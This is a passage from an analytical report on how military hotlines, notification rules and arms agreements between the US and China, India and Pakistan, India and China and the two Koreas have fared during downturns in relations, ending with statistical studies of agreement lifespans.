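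Russia's conduct in February 2023 is the best case for distinguishing these explanations. Russia stopped sending New START notices but kept sending launch notices. Both went over the same line and through the same officers, so cost cannot explain the difference. The New START notices gave Washington the locations of Russian missiles and bombers, information Moscow could withhold to apply pressure. A launch notice protects the country that sends it, because Russia does not want American officers to mistake a test for an attack. Legal form also helped, since the 1988 agreement was a separate text that Putin could leave in force while suspending the treaty.

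Launch notices protect the country that sends them, but they can still become a bargaining chip when the other side does not reciprocate. In 2008 Russia stopped sending notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement among more than 100 countries, and complained that the United States was not sending any. The United States began sending its own in 2010 to encourage Russia to resume.

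## US–China military and cyber agreements from 1998 to 2024

In January 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold annual naval safety meetings like those the American and Soviet navies had continued to hold after 1979. One government, usually China's, has stopped attending during most periods of poor relations since then, but the meetings have resumed each time, most recently in 2024. The two governments have also set up two hotlines, signed two memoranda on military conduct and promised not to hack each other's companies for commercial gain. China has not formally withdrawn from any of these agreements, but it has often declined to use them when relations were at their worst.

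### The maritime agreement

William Cohen, the American defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998, in the lull that followed Jiang Zemin's state visit. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings if both sides want them. Both must approve the agenda, so either can keep a subject off it. A government that cannot attend need only notify the other in writing.

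Unlike the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, the 1998 US–China agreement has no rules on how ships should behave when they meet. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". Former US official Randy Schriver recalled that it would otherwise have been called an incidents-at-sea agreement, but Washington wanted to avoid echoing the Cold War. He thought China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the agreement.

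The two sides met irregularly long before China cancelled the talks in 2022. They took eight years to arrange their first joint search-and-rescue exercise, held no meetings under the agreement in 2007 and skipped the annual session in 2011. China sent only naval officers, although many of the dangerous encounters involved aircraft. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not join a scheduled video session because the two sides could not agree on the agenda.

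### Who answers the phone

The United States and China set up a direct telephone line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the Chinese military held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers. After Prueher visited China in 1997, an American officer had written that the visit's main benefit might be that in another crisis "Adm. Prueher now has the phone number". Prueher called on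 the day of the collision, but for hours no senior Chinese officer would talk to him. Officials in Beijing probably wanted to wait until their leaders had settled on a position.

A hotline between the two defence ministries took longer to arrange. Washington proposed it in February 2004, and China agreed in principle in November 2007, the same month it refused shelter in Hong Kong to two American minesweepers in distress. They signed the agreement in February 2008. Admiral Timothy Keating first used the link that May, to tell a Chinese general about two American transport planes bringing earthquake relief to Sichuan. When Chinese vessels harassed the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable in March 2009, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, did not use it. According to Kan, the Chinese military did not agree to actually use the link until May 2011. By 2013 senior officers were using it for routine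 calls.

The link was most useful in the autumn of 2020, when relations had collapsed over Covid-19 and American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng on 30 October and reportedly promised to warn him before any attack. Milley called again on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, writes that the first call seems to have calmed a dangerous misunderstanding. The public account comes mostly from American journalists and Milley, so it is hard to know how worried Li was or how much the call helped.

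In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who refused. China's defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

China refused these calls in 1999, 2001 and 2023, when it was angry and answering would have meant listening to an American explanation before Beijing had decided how to respond. It took them in 2020, when the Chinese military feared an attack and only the Americans could tell it whether one was coming. Four episodes are a small sample, but they fit the repeated-game account of when a hotline survives a downturn.

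### Memoranda on exercises and encounters

Xi Jinping proposed military confidence-building measures to Barack Obama at Sunnylands in June 2013. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane. According to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, a study of maritime risk in East Asia, this incident pushed Washington to seek assurances. But Kan dates the first of the five negotiating sessions to July, so the near-miss probably sped up the talks rather than starting them. The defence ministers signed two memoranda in November 2014.

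The memorandum on encounters collects existing rules, mainly the international collision regulations and a code for unplanned encounters. Pacific navies adopted that code in April 2014, after China's navy had blocked it in 2012. An annex in November 2014 covered meetings between ships, and another in September 2015 covered aircraft. Under the aircraft annex, pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", according to the Macau Daily Times.

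The other memorandum is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014). Despite its title, neither of its original annexes requires either side to announce an exercise or a missile test. One has the two ministries voluntarily brief each other on policy documents and speeches, and the other lets them invite each other's observers to exercises with at least eight weeks' notice. A third annex, added in 2015, set rules for using the military hotline.

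Washington most wanted an annex on missile launches, but the two sides had not agreed on one by the end of 2024. China had signed a launch-notice agreement with Russia in 2009, so it did not object to such notices in principle. It gave Washington some warning before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A one-off warning is useful, but it does not establish a regular practice that either government could protest the other ending.

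The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) correctly predicted that the encounter rules would not prevent every incident because they did not settle the underlying dispute. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American commanders then reported that such intercepts almost stopped after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. These are American counts of what Americans considered risky, but the swing was large and the rules did not change, so Chinese pilots seem to have responded more to orders from above than to the memorandum.

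### The promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack trade secrets to help its own companies, or knowingly support such hacking. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), they also agreed to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline for disputes over requests for help. The promise counts as an arms limit because it bans an activity, while the talks and the hotline are risk-reduction measures.

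The 2015 U.S.–China cybersecurity agreement owed little to goodwill. A week before the summit, Obama told business leaders that Washington was preparing measures that would significantly strain the relationship. Mussington (2015) pointed out in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* that the agreement also had no procedure for deciding whether either side had broken it.

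The best public data come from the security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 break-ins, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly break-ins fell by over 90 per cent, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

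FireEye's monthly count must include intrusions still under way from earlier months, because 262 break-ins over nearly three and a half years average only about six new ones a month. The count would therefore fall if companies found and expelled hackers faster, even if the hackers were just as busy. FireEye could also see only part of the activity, mainly through its own customers.

A fall this large is unlikely to be a measurement error, but it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives several other causes. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, the first such charges against officials of a foreign government. Security companies had been publicly exposing Chinese hacking units since early 2013. Xi was also bringing the military's scattered hacking operations under central control and punishing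 officials who used state resources for their own purposes.

A Lawfare post interprets the same data more favorably to the agreement, describing a steady decline before the summit and a rapid drop in intellectual property theft after it. But FireEye still detected 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The hackers may have become harder to detect or moved to other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

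The trade war of 2018 was the first downturn in relations since the promise. That July, James Lewis, a cyber policy expert, believed the promise was mostly holding but that the trade war could break it (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, asked whether China was violating the promise, replied, "We think they are", but added that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. In December, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. The two countries held the ministerial talks three times by the end of 2016 and once more, under a new name, in October 2017. They do not appear to have held them since.

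The threat of sanctions probably reduced hacking more than the promise did, since hacking started to fall soon after the first charges and Beijing made the promise when sanctions looked close. Military reform may explain both the fall in hacking and its return, because hacking could recover once the Ministry of State Security had taken over work from army units. Either way, the promise restrained commercial hacking for about three years at most.

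### The 2020 trade deal

Donald Trump and the Chinese vice-premier, Liu He, signed the "Phase One" trade deal on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, but by the economist Chad Bown's count it bought none of the extra. The deal required China to extend its trade-secrets law to cover electronic intrusion, but it did not address military encounters, hotlines or accidents. The two governments signed no risk-reduction measure during the lull, which had ended by March. In July the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston.

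The lull was probably too short to produce a new agreement, since the 2014 memoranda took 17 months from Xi's proposal to signature. But the annex on missile launches had been under discussion since 2014, and neither government used the lull to finish it. Trade officials had negotiated the truce, which included no deadline or instructions for military officials.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

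When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to restore military contacts and to hold government talks on AI. The two governments then held a single session on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says the two sides at least identified areas of risk that needed more work.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of American risk-reduction proposals, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so by agreeing to it China visibly differed with Russia. Sullivan helped run this policy and has reason to present the statement as an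 achievement, but his account of the slow negotiations is believable.

Like the 1973 US–Soviet agreement on preventing nuclear war, the statement created no office or meeting, and neither government can check how the other's nuclear command system works. Neither side repudiated the statement when relations soured in the tariff war of 2025, but it called for no action that outsiders could observe.

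| Agreement | Signed in a lull? | In later downturns |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline, 1998 | Yes | Jiang avoided Clinton's calls for a week in 1999 |
| Maritime agreement, 1998 | Yes | Interrupted repeatedly, then revived |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | No | Unused in 2009, used in 2020, refused in 2023 |
| Notification memorandum, 2014 | Yes | In force, with little public sign of use |
| Encounter rules, 2014–15 | Yes | In force, with many breaches by American accounts |
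| Commercial hacking promise, 2015 | Yes, under threat of sanctions | Broken by late 2018, according to US officials |
| Cybercrime talks and hotline, 2015 | Yes | Talks apparently stopped after 2017 |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Yes | Not repudiated, but impossible to check |

### Suspended and revived

China suspended or cancelled military talks after the Belgrade bombing, after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, also restricted military contacts in 2001 after the EP-3 collision.

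| Trigger | First scheduled talks to resume | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | Defence consultations, January 2000 | 8 months |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Special maritime meeting, September 2001 | 5 months |
| Taiwan arms sale, October 2008 | Defence policy talks, February 2009 | 4 months |
| Taiwan arms sale, January 2010 | Maritime talks, October 2010 | 9 months |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | Defence policy talks, January 2024 | 17 months |

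The gaps add up to 43 months, about an eighth of the time between January 1998 and November 2026, but they came when relations were worst. The balloon incident, for example, happened six months into the longest gap.

Suspending talks suits Beijing because it is visible, easy to reverse and does Beijing little harm. Kan records that the Chinese military blamed each break on American "obstacles", such as arms sales and reconnaissance flights, and treated contact as something Washington had to earn. In 1980, by contrast, Washington went ahead with its annual review with the Soviet navy. After a suspension, an agreement with no end date is easy to revive because officials can schedule the next meeting without negotiating a new text.

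Whether talks survive a downturn in relations also seems to depend on its cause. Chinese and American officers held a maritime working-group meeting in Shanghai on 2–3 April 2025, the week that Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and met again that November. The tariff war did not interrupt the maritime talks, whereas Pelosi's visit to Taiwan had stopped them for 20 months.

The latest annual session took place in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026. The two sides reviewed how they had carried out the 2014 encounter rules that year and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that officers also met in Hawaii in May and that a separate crisis communication group met in Washington on 2–3 November. Both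 accounts are from Chinese state media and mention no specific incidents. According to both, the purpose of the session was to carry out the consensus between Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Talks that officials justify by the leaders' good relations are easy to cancel when those relations sour, and the same could happen to the AI channel and crisis memorandum the two governments agreed on in 2026.

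### The Chinese case against safer patrols

Chinese officers have a serious argument for keeping these agreements weak. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol within 200 nautical miles of China's coast, in the zone where China controls fishing and seabed resources. The United States holds that any navy may operate there, while China objects to military surveillance in the zone and sees the patrols themselves as the danger. On this view, a rule that makes close encounters safer lets the United States patrol at less risk and helps normalize the patrols. Fear of a collision is one of the few things that might persuade the United States to keep its distance, so China would give up leverage by removing it.

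At the 2010 maritime talks, the Chinese side would not accept that an accident was possible and said American operations would be to blame for any collision. Li Shangfu, then defence minister, argued similarly in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. The 2014 memorandum left the legal dispute open, and Kan notes that it does not prejudice either side's view of military activity in the zone.

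The argument's weakness is that danger has not kept the Americans away. Their reconnaissance flights near China resumed in May 2001, about five weeks after the EP-3 collision. China also uses the freedom it objects to. Its navy operated in the American exclusive economic zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2012, and it sent a spy ship to watch the 2014 Hawaii exercise that its own warships had joined. In 2011 the commander of the US Seventh Fleet complained that Chinese warships ignored radio calls in Asia but answered them off Somalia, where both navies were hunting pirates, so Chinese crews evidently knew how to use a safety channel.

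## India–Pakistan, India–China and the two Koreas as comparison cases

India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025, Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other in the Himalayas in 2020, and North Korea shelled a South Korean island in 2010. No American agreement with Moscow or Beijing has been tested by open war between its signatories. The Asian rivals have set up hotlines, notification rules and rules of conduct much like those of the superpowers, and their downturns have been harsher. Several of their agreements failed, but India and Pakistan have carried out one of theirs every year since 1992.

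### Lists of nuclear sites

India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and each gives the other a list of its own sites every 1 January. The promise predates the crisis of 1986–87, when India held a huge exercise called Brasstacks near the border and Pakistan moved its armoured forces forward in response. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, traces the promise to a joint press conference by Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq on 17 December 1985. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan received reports that India might do the same to Pakistani uranium enrichment plants. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would hit nuclear sites in Mumbai in return.

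Negotiators put the promise in writing between 1986 and 1988, with encouragement from the Reagan administration. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's new prime minister, signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, during a short lull that ended with the uprising in Kashmir the following year. The two governments ratified it in January 1991, after another crisis, and exchanged their first lists a year later.

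The agreement requires very little. It bans "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to," a nuclear site, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988). Each government decides what goes on its own list of sites. Mehmood calculates from the 1999 lists, the only public ones, that the coordinates locate a site only to within a radius of three to six kilometres, which is too imprecise for aiming a missile. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contact between officials but gave it up because India suspected it would lead to inspections. The routine therefore consists only of a diplomat in each capital handing over a list once a year.

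The two governments have kept exchanging lists of nuclear installations through later crises. They did so on 1 January 2002, when both armies had mobilised after an attack on India's parliament. In May 2025 they fired missiles, drones and artillery at each other for four days, the worst fighting between them since 1999, according to *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025). Less than eight months later they exchanged the lists for the 35th consecutive time, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement the only one between the two countries that they have always carried out.

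It is harder to show whether the India–Pakistan ban on attacking nuclear sites restrains either country. Critics such as the nuclear analyst Toby Dalton think that the ban is mostly symbolic and that fear of retaliation protects the sites. Mehmood replies that both countries kept air defences around their sites on high alert in the 1980s and apparently relaxed them afterwards, but military plans are secret, so this is only suggestive. In August 2026 India's former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, said that an Indian munition searching for radars in May 2025 might have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear site by mistake, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). An accident would not breach the agreement, which bans attacks "aimed at" a site, and the agreement did not require India to tell Pakistan about one.

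### Missile notices and the Kargil war

In February 1999, nine months after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Their officials signed a memorandum promising advance notice of ballistic missile tests, immediate notice of nuclear accidents and a future agreement on incidents at sea. Pakistani soldiers were already moving into positions on the Indian side of the Kashmir ceasefire line, near Kargil. India discovered them in May and fought until July to push them out. Sharif later claimed that the army had not told him about the operation, which Pakistani generals dispute. If Sharif was right, his government made these commitments without control over the army, which could wreck them.

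The Kargil conflict ended the lull within three months, but notices of missile tests continued. India told Pakistan about an Agni missile test in January 2003, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That March Pakistan complained that India had given no warning of another test, a day after Pakistan had sent notice of its own. Pakistan evidently still expected India to notify it.

The two governments wrote a fuller agreement during the next lull, and their foreign secretaries signed it in October 2005. *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window, compared with 24 hours in the US–Soviet agreement of 1988. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border and impact areas at least 75. The notices are confidential and go through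 foreign ministries and embassies. The agreement runs in five-year terms, and either side can leave on six months' notice.

The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan on notifying each other of missile tests leaves out cruise missiles, as Arms Control Today pointed out at the time. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile in August 2005. The gap mattered in March 2022, when India accidentally launched a missile that came down in Pakistan's Khanewal district. Dawn reported that India acknowledged the launch only after Pakistan's army had announced it, and that Pakistan's foreign ministry asked why India had not shared the information at once. The two armies had a working hotline. The weapon was a cruise missile without a nuclear warhead, and its launch was not a test, so neither the 2005 agreement nor the rules on nuclear accidents clearly applied.

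In March 2024 Pakistan confirmed that India had given notice of its Agni-5 test but said the notice came less than three days before the test, according to The Week's *Pakistan urges India to comply with stipulated timeline of flight testing* (2024). There is less evidence from after the 2025 fighting. Chatham House's *An imminent Indian ballistic missile test highlights escalation risks* (2025) describes four warnings to pilots that India issued that December before a long-range test. Those warnings are public, so they don't show that India also told Pakistan directly.

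### Two ships and one rule

An agreement of April 1991, which requires advance notice of large exercises, reflects the lesson of Brasstacks more clearly. It came four years and another Kashmir crisis later. Article 10 requires warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart in international waters. On 15 September 2026 an Indian and a Pakistani warship collided in the Arabian Sea. India accused the Pakistani ship of breaching Article 10 (Hindustan Times, *India protests Pakistan warship collision*, 2026), and Pakistan accused the Indian ship of the same breach (Hussain, *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation*, 2026).

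Ahmad Saeed, a retired Pakistani vice admiral, told Hussain that the article sets a distance but gives no rules for manoeuvring and no procedure for investigating an incident. The two navies also have no hotline, and no incidents-at-sea agreement 27 years after the Lahore memorandum promised one. American and Soviet naval officers could settle such complaints directly, even in 1983, whereas India and Pakistan summoned each other's diplomats to protest and each published its own version of events.

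### The Himalayan border

India and China fought a war over their border in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. After a long standoff at Sumdorong Chu in 1986–87, Rajiv Gandhi's visit to Beijing in December 1988 began a lull that lasted, with interruptions, for about three decades. In September 1993 the two governments agreed to respect the Line of Actual Control, which separates the territory each of them holds, and to keep few troops near it. A second agreement, in November 1996, barred both sides from holding exercises of more than one division (about 15,000 troops) close to the line, flying combat aircraft within 10 kilometres of it or opening fire within two kilometres of it.

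India and China also promised to exchange maps showing where each thought the Line of Actual Control lay. They exchanged maps only for its short middle sector before the process stalled, so the rules applied along a line whose position remained in dispute. Even so, patrols shouted at and shoved each other for a quarter of a century without a death, and standoffs in 2013 and 2017 ended peacefully.

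In spring 2020, as India was improving its roads in Ladakh, China moved large forces up to the Line of Actual Control. On 15 June soldiers from the two sides fought in the Galwan valley with clubs and stones. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the Indian soldiers had been carrying guns but had not fired because of the agreements. The troop limits had already failed, but the rule against shooting held that night, the deadliest on the border in more than four decades. The rule weakened afterwards, as India gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms and, in September, each side accused the other of firing warning shots.

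Since then the two armies have separated their troops with buffer zones at several points, and in October 2024 they agreed on patrols in the last two disputed areas. CSIS's *What Does India's Hypersonic Missile Test Mean?* notes that Indian experts disagreed about whether the patrol deal was a strategic shift or a tactical move. Caution seems right, because the deal settles patrolling rights but leaves the larger build-up in place. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lalwani (2026) still described the border threat as persistent.

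### The Korean buffer zones

The 2018 military agreement between the Koreas followed the most alarming year on the peninsula in decades. In 2017 North Korea tested intercontinental missiles and its most powerful nuclear device, and Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". The 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea gave both sides a reason to talk, and their defence ministers signed the agreement in Pyongyang on 19 September. It banned artillery drills and large field exercises within five kilometres of the land border, banned firing in wide zones at sea, and kept aircraft up to 40 kilometres from the border. Each side also had to remove 11 guard posts.

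The inter-Korean military agreement started well. By December 2018 both sides had cleared the agreed guard posts, and soldiers had walked across to inspect each other's work. But the joint military committee that was to supervise the agreement never met, and the talks between Trump and Kim Jong Un collapsed in Hanoi in February 2019. That November, North Korean coastal guns fired in a no-fire zone. In 2020 North Korea blew up the two countries' liaison office, and in late 2022 it repeatedly fired shells into the no-fire zones at sea.

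In November 2023, after North Korea launched a spy satellite, South Korea suspended the flight limits to resume surveillance near the border. A day later North Korea renounced the whole agreement. It rearmed its guard posts and in January 2024 fired about 200 shells near two South Korean islands. South Korea suspended the remaining terms that June, after North Korea sent over balloons full of rubbish. The agreement had lasted a little over five years, and North Korea had been breaking parts of it for most of that time. In August 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to restore it in stages.

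### Who gains from a breach

According to the repeated-game argument, an agreement will last when cheating brings little gain. A rough test is whether either army would be better off the next day if it alone broke the rule.

| Measure | Gain from breaking it alone | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear lists, 1988 | Little, since the other side could strike back | Both have exchanged lists every year since 1992 |
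| Missile-test notices, 1999 and 2005 | Little | Mostly working up to 2024, with late and missing notices |
| India–Pakistan chemical weapons ban, 1992 | A secret stock | India declared a stock in 1997 |
| No gunfire on the India–China line, 1996 | Little, since the other side would shoot too | Held at Galwan, weaker since |
| Troop limits on the India–China line, 1993 and 1996 | Ground | Failed in 2020 |
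| Korean flight limits, 2018 | Surveillance, mainly for South Korea | South Korea suspended them in 2023 |
| Korean limits on firing, 2018 | Pressure, mainly for North Korea | North Korea broke them from 2019 |

The pattern fits, but anyone filling in the middle column already knows the outcomes, which may bias the entries. The potential gain also doesn't explain the timing. Either army could have taken ground in the Himalayas at any point after 1996, but neither tried it on this scale until 2020. By then, better roads and railways had probably made a quick build-up easier for China, and India's road building gave China a reason to act before those roads were finished.

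A fairer check compares two measures between the same governments in the same downturn. In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which had survived three wars. India lies upstream, so it lost little by stopping the regular meetings and river data, while Pakistan needed both. Yet India handed over its nuclear list as usual the following January. The two countries also still exchange lists of prisoners twice a year. Xinhua's *Pakistan, India exchange updated lists of prisoners under consular access agreement* (2026) reports the July 2026 exchange. Each country holds the other's citizens, so both would lose news of their own citizens if the exchanges stopped.

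North Korea's use of its telephone lines fits the same pattern. In April 2023 it stopped answering the lines to South Korea, as it had in earlier quarrels, which puts pressure on Seoul. But in October 2024, when it was about to fortify the border, it telephoned the American military to prevent an accidental clash. That warning protected North Korea's own soldiers from being shot at.

### How far regional rivals resemble great powers

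Unequal strength made broad agreements harder to reach in South Asia than they may be between great powers. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 to extend the 1988 ban on attacking nuclear sites to cities and economic targets. Pakistan, whose defence budget is about one-eleventh of India's, relies on the threat of nuclear weapons to offset India's larger army. Mehmood recounts that in 1994 Pakistan asked India to pull back troops, aircraft and long-range artillery in exchange, and India did not take up the offer. The United States and China are much closer in strength, so the failure to widen the 1988 agreement is weak evidence of what those two countries could negotiate.

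Outside powers can also make it easier for regional rivals to reach agreements. Washington urged India and Pakistan to finish the 1988 agreement, and both avoided American sanctions in 1989 partly because they had signed it. No government can put similar pressure on both Washington and Beijing. A forecaster who added these agreements to the superpower cases would therefore overstate how readily two great powers sign.

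China's border with India is the most useful of the three cases for forecasting China's behavior, because it shows how Beijing treats rules of conduct with another nuclear power. China followed those rules for decades, then massed troops when it had something to gain, and later negotiated local arrangements without restoring the old limits. But China was the stronger side there. Against the United States, it has more often used a weaker side's tactics, such as refusing calls and cancelling talks, and has taken fewer risks with large forces.

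## Statistical studies of how long arms agreements last

In the case histories, hotlines and notification rules usually outlived caps on weapons. But these histories cover a few dozen famous agreements, which may not be representative. Larger datasets offer a partial check. Like the histories, they suggest that rivals sign more arms limits when relations are good, but the main studies don't directly test whether those agreements survive a downturn.

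Most of the specialised studies are student theses. A university committee examined each one, but usually a single author scored the cases, already knowing how each had turned out. The datasets are useful, but the conclusions are less certain than their precise figures make them look.

### Counting agreements that have not ended

Any study of lifespans has to deal with right-censoring, which occurs when some agreements are still running at the time of the study. Suppose three of six agreements ended after 3, 8 and 12 years, and the other three are still running after 5, 10 and 20 years. Averaging the three that ended gives less than eight years, which is too short because it leaves out the agreements still running.

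Survival analysis counts each agreement for as long as it has been observed. An agreement still in force after five years counts as a survivor at year 3, then leaves the calculation after year 5 without counting as a failure. For each age at which an agreement ended, the researcher calculates the share of agreements still under observation that lasted past that age, then multiplies these shares to estimate how likely an agreement is to last a given time.

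| Year of an ending | Agreements still under observation | Share that survived | Estimated chance of lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 8 | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 12 | 2 | 1/2 | 31% |

The estimated chance that an agreement is still in force first falls below half at year 12, so the median lifespan is 12 years. A regression can then test whether, for example, treaties run a lower risk of ending each year than less formal agreements.

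The method assumes that agreements still in force face the same risks as others did at the same age. That is doubtful for agreements between rivals, because one signed early in a long calm can reach its tenth year without going through a downturn in relations. Counting the downturns an agreement has gone through would suit the question better than counting its years.

### Treaties and executive agreements

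The largest study of this kind is the legal scholar Julian Nyarko's survival analysis of 7,966 American agreements. Nyarko found that treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, last longer than executive agreements, which presidents conclude without that vote. The sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But arms agreements with rivals are a tiny share of what the United States signs, so the average result may not apply to them.

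The form of an agreement could itself make it last. A president who leaves a treaty breaks a more public promise, and other governments may expect the next president to feel bound by it. Or presidents may send the Senate only the agreements that already have broad support, which would have lasted in any form.

Differences in political support alone could make treaties much more likely to last than executive agreements. Suppose that 90 per cent of agreements with deep support last twenty years, against 50 per cent of those with shallow support, whatever their legal form. If 80 per cent of treaties have deep support, 82 per cent of treaties will last (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). If only 30 per cent of executive agreements have deep support, 62 per cent of them will last, which is 20 percentage points lower. A regression can adjust for subject and partner, but not for depth of support, because nobody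 records it. A better test would use agreements whose form depended on something unrelated to support for them, such as how many Senate seats the president's party held that year.

Arms control further complicates the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement, because governments tend to put their hardest promises into treaties. The ABM and INF treaties have ended, while the hotline memorandum is still in effect. A treaty may therefore last longer than an executive agreement on the same subject, even though treaties end sooner than other arms agreements. Nyarko's result is a reason to hold out for a Senate-approved AI treaty with China only if the treaty form itself makes agreements last longer.

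### Forty-three negotiations

Nelson's Berkeley dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (2013), studied 43 arms negotiations between 1945 and 2010, all involving the United States. Student assistants recorded the aims, terms and outcome of each. Success at this stage meant reaching an agreement, which 35 of the 43 negotiations did (81 per cent, though the dissertation reports 78). Seven of the eight negotiations that sought only transparency, such as notifications or better communication, succeeded. The exception was presumably the 1958 conference on surprise attack.

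These rates are weak evidence of how often a lull produces an agreement, because the sample includes only talks that had already opened. The political scientist Sarah Kreps used a broader dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never entered into force, but it still omits agreements that were never proposed. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis from the University of Denver, cites Kreps's finding that an agreement is more likely to become binding if it builds on an earlier one. The 1984 hotline upgrade is an example.

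Nelson applied survival curves to the talks themselves. About three-quarters ended within four years, in success or failure, and only half of those that ended in the next six years succeeded. Nelson therefore suggests that officials might scale back their efforts after four years. That doesn't follow, because talks on hard subjects take longer and also fail more often, so their length may not be what makes them fail. The START I talks took nine years and produced one of the most effective treaties of the period.

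#### How the agreements fared

When Nelson wrote, 24 of the 35 agreements were still in force, so it was impossible to calculate a typical lifespan. Six had entered into force and ended. SALT I, START I and a 2002 US–Russian treaty on warheads had fixed terms. A protocol on Soviet weapons left in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had served its purpose, and an export-control arrangement among Western allies was replaced by a successor. Only the ABM Treaty ended because a party withdrew. None of the six was a hotline or a notification rule, which is consistent with the case histories. But "in force" is a generous standard, because it includes dormant agreements such as the 1973 pledge to consult.

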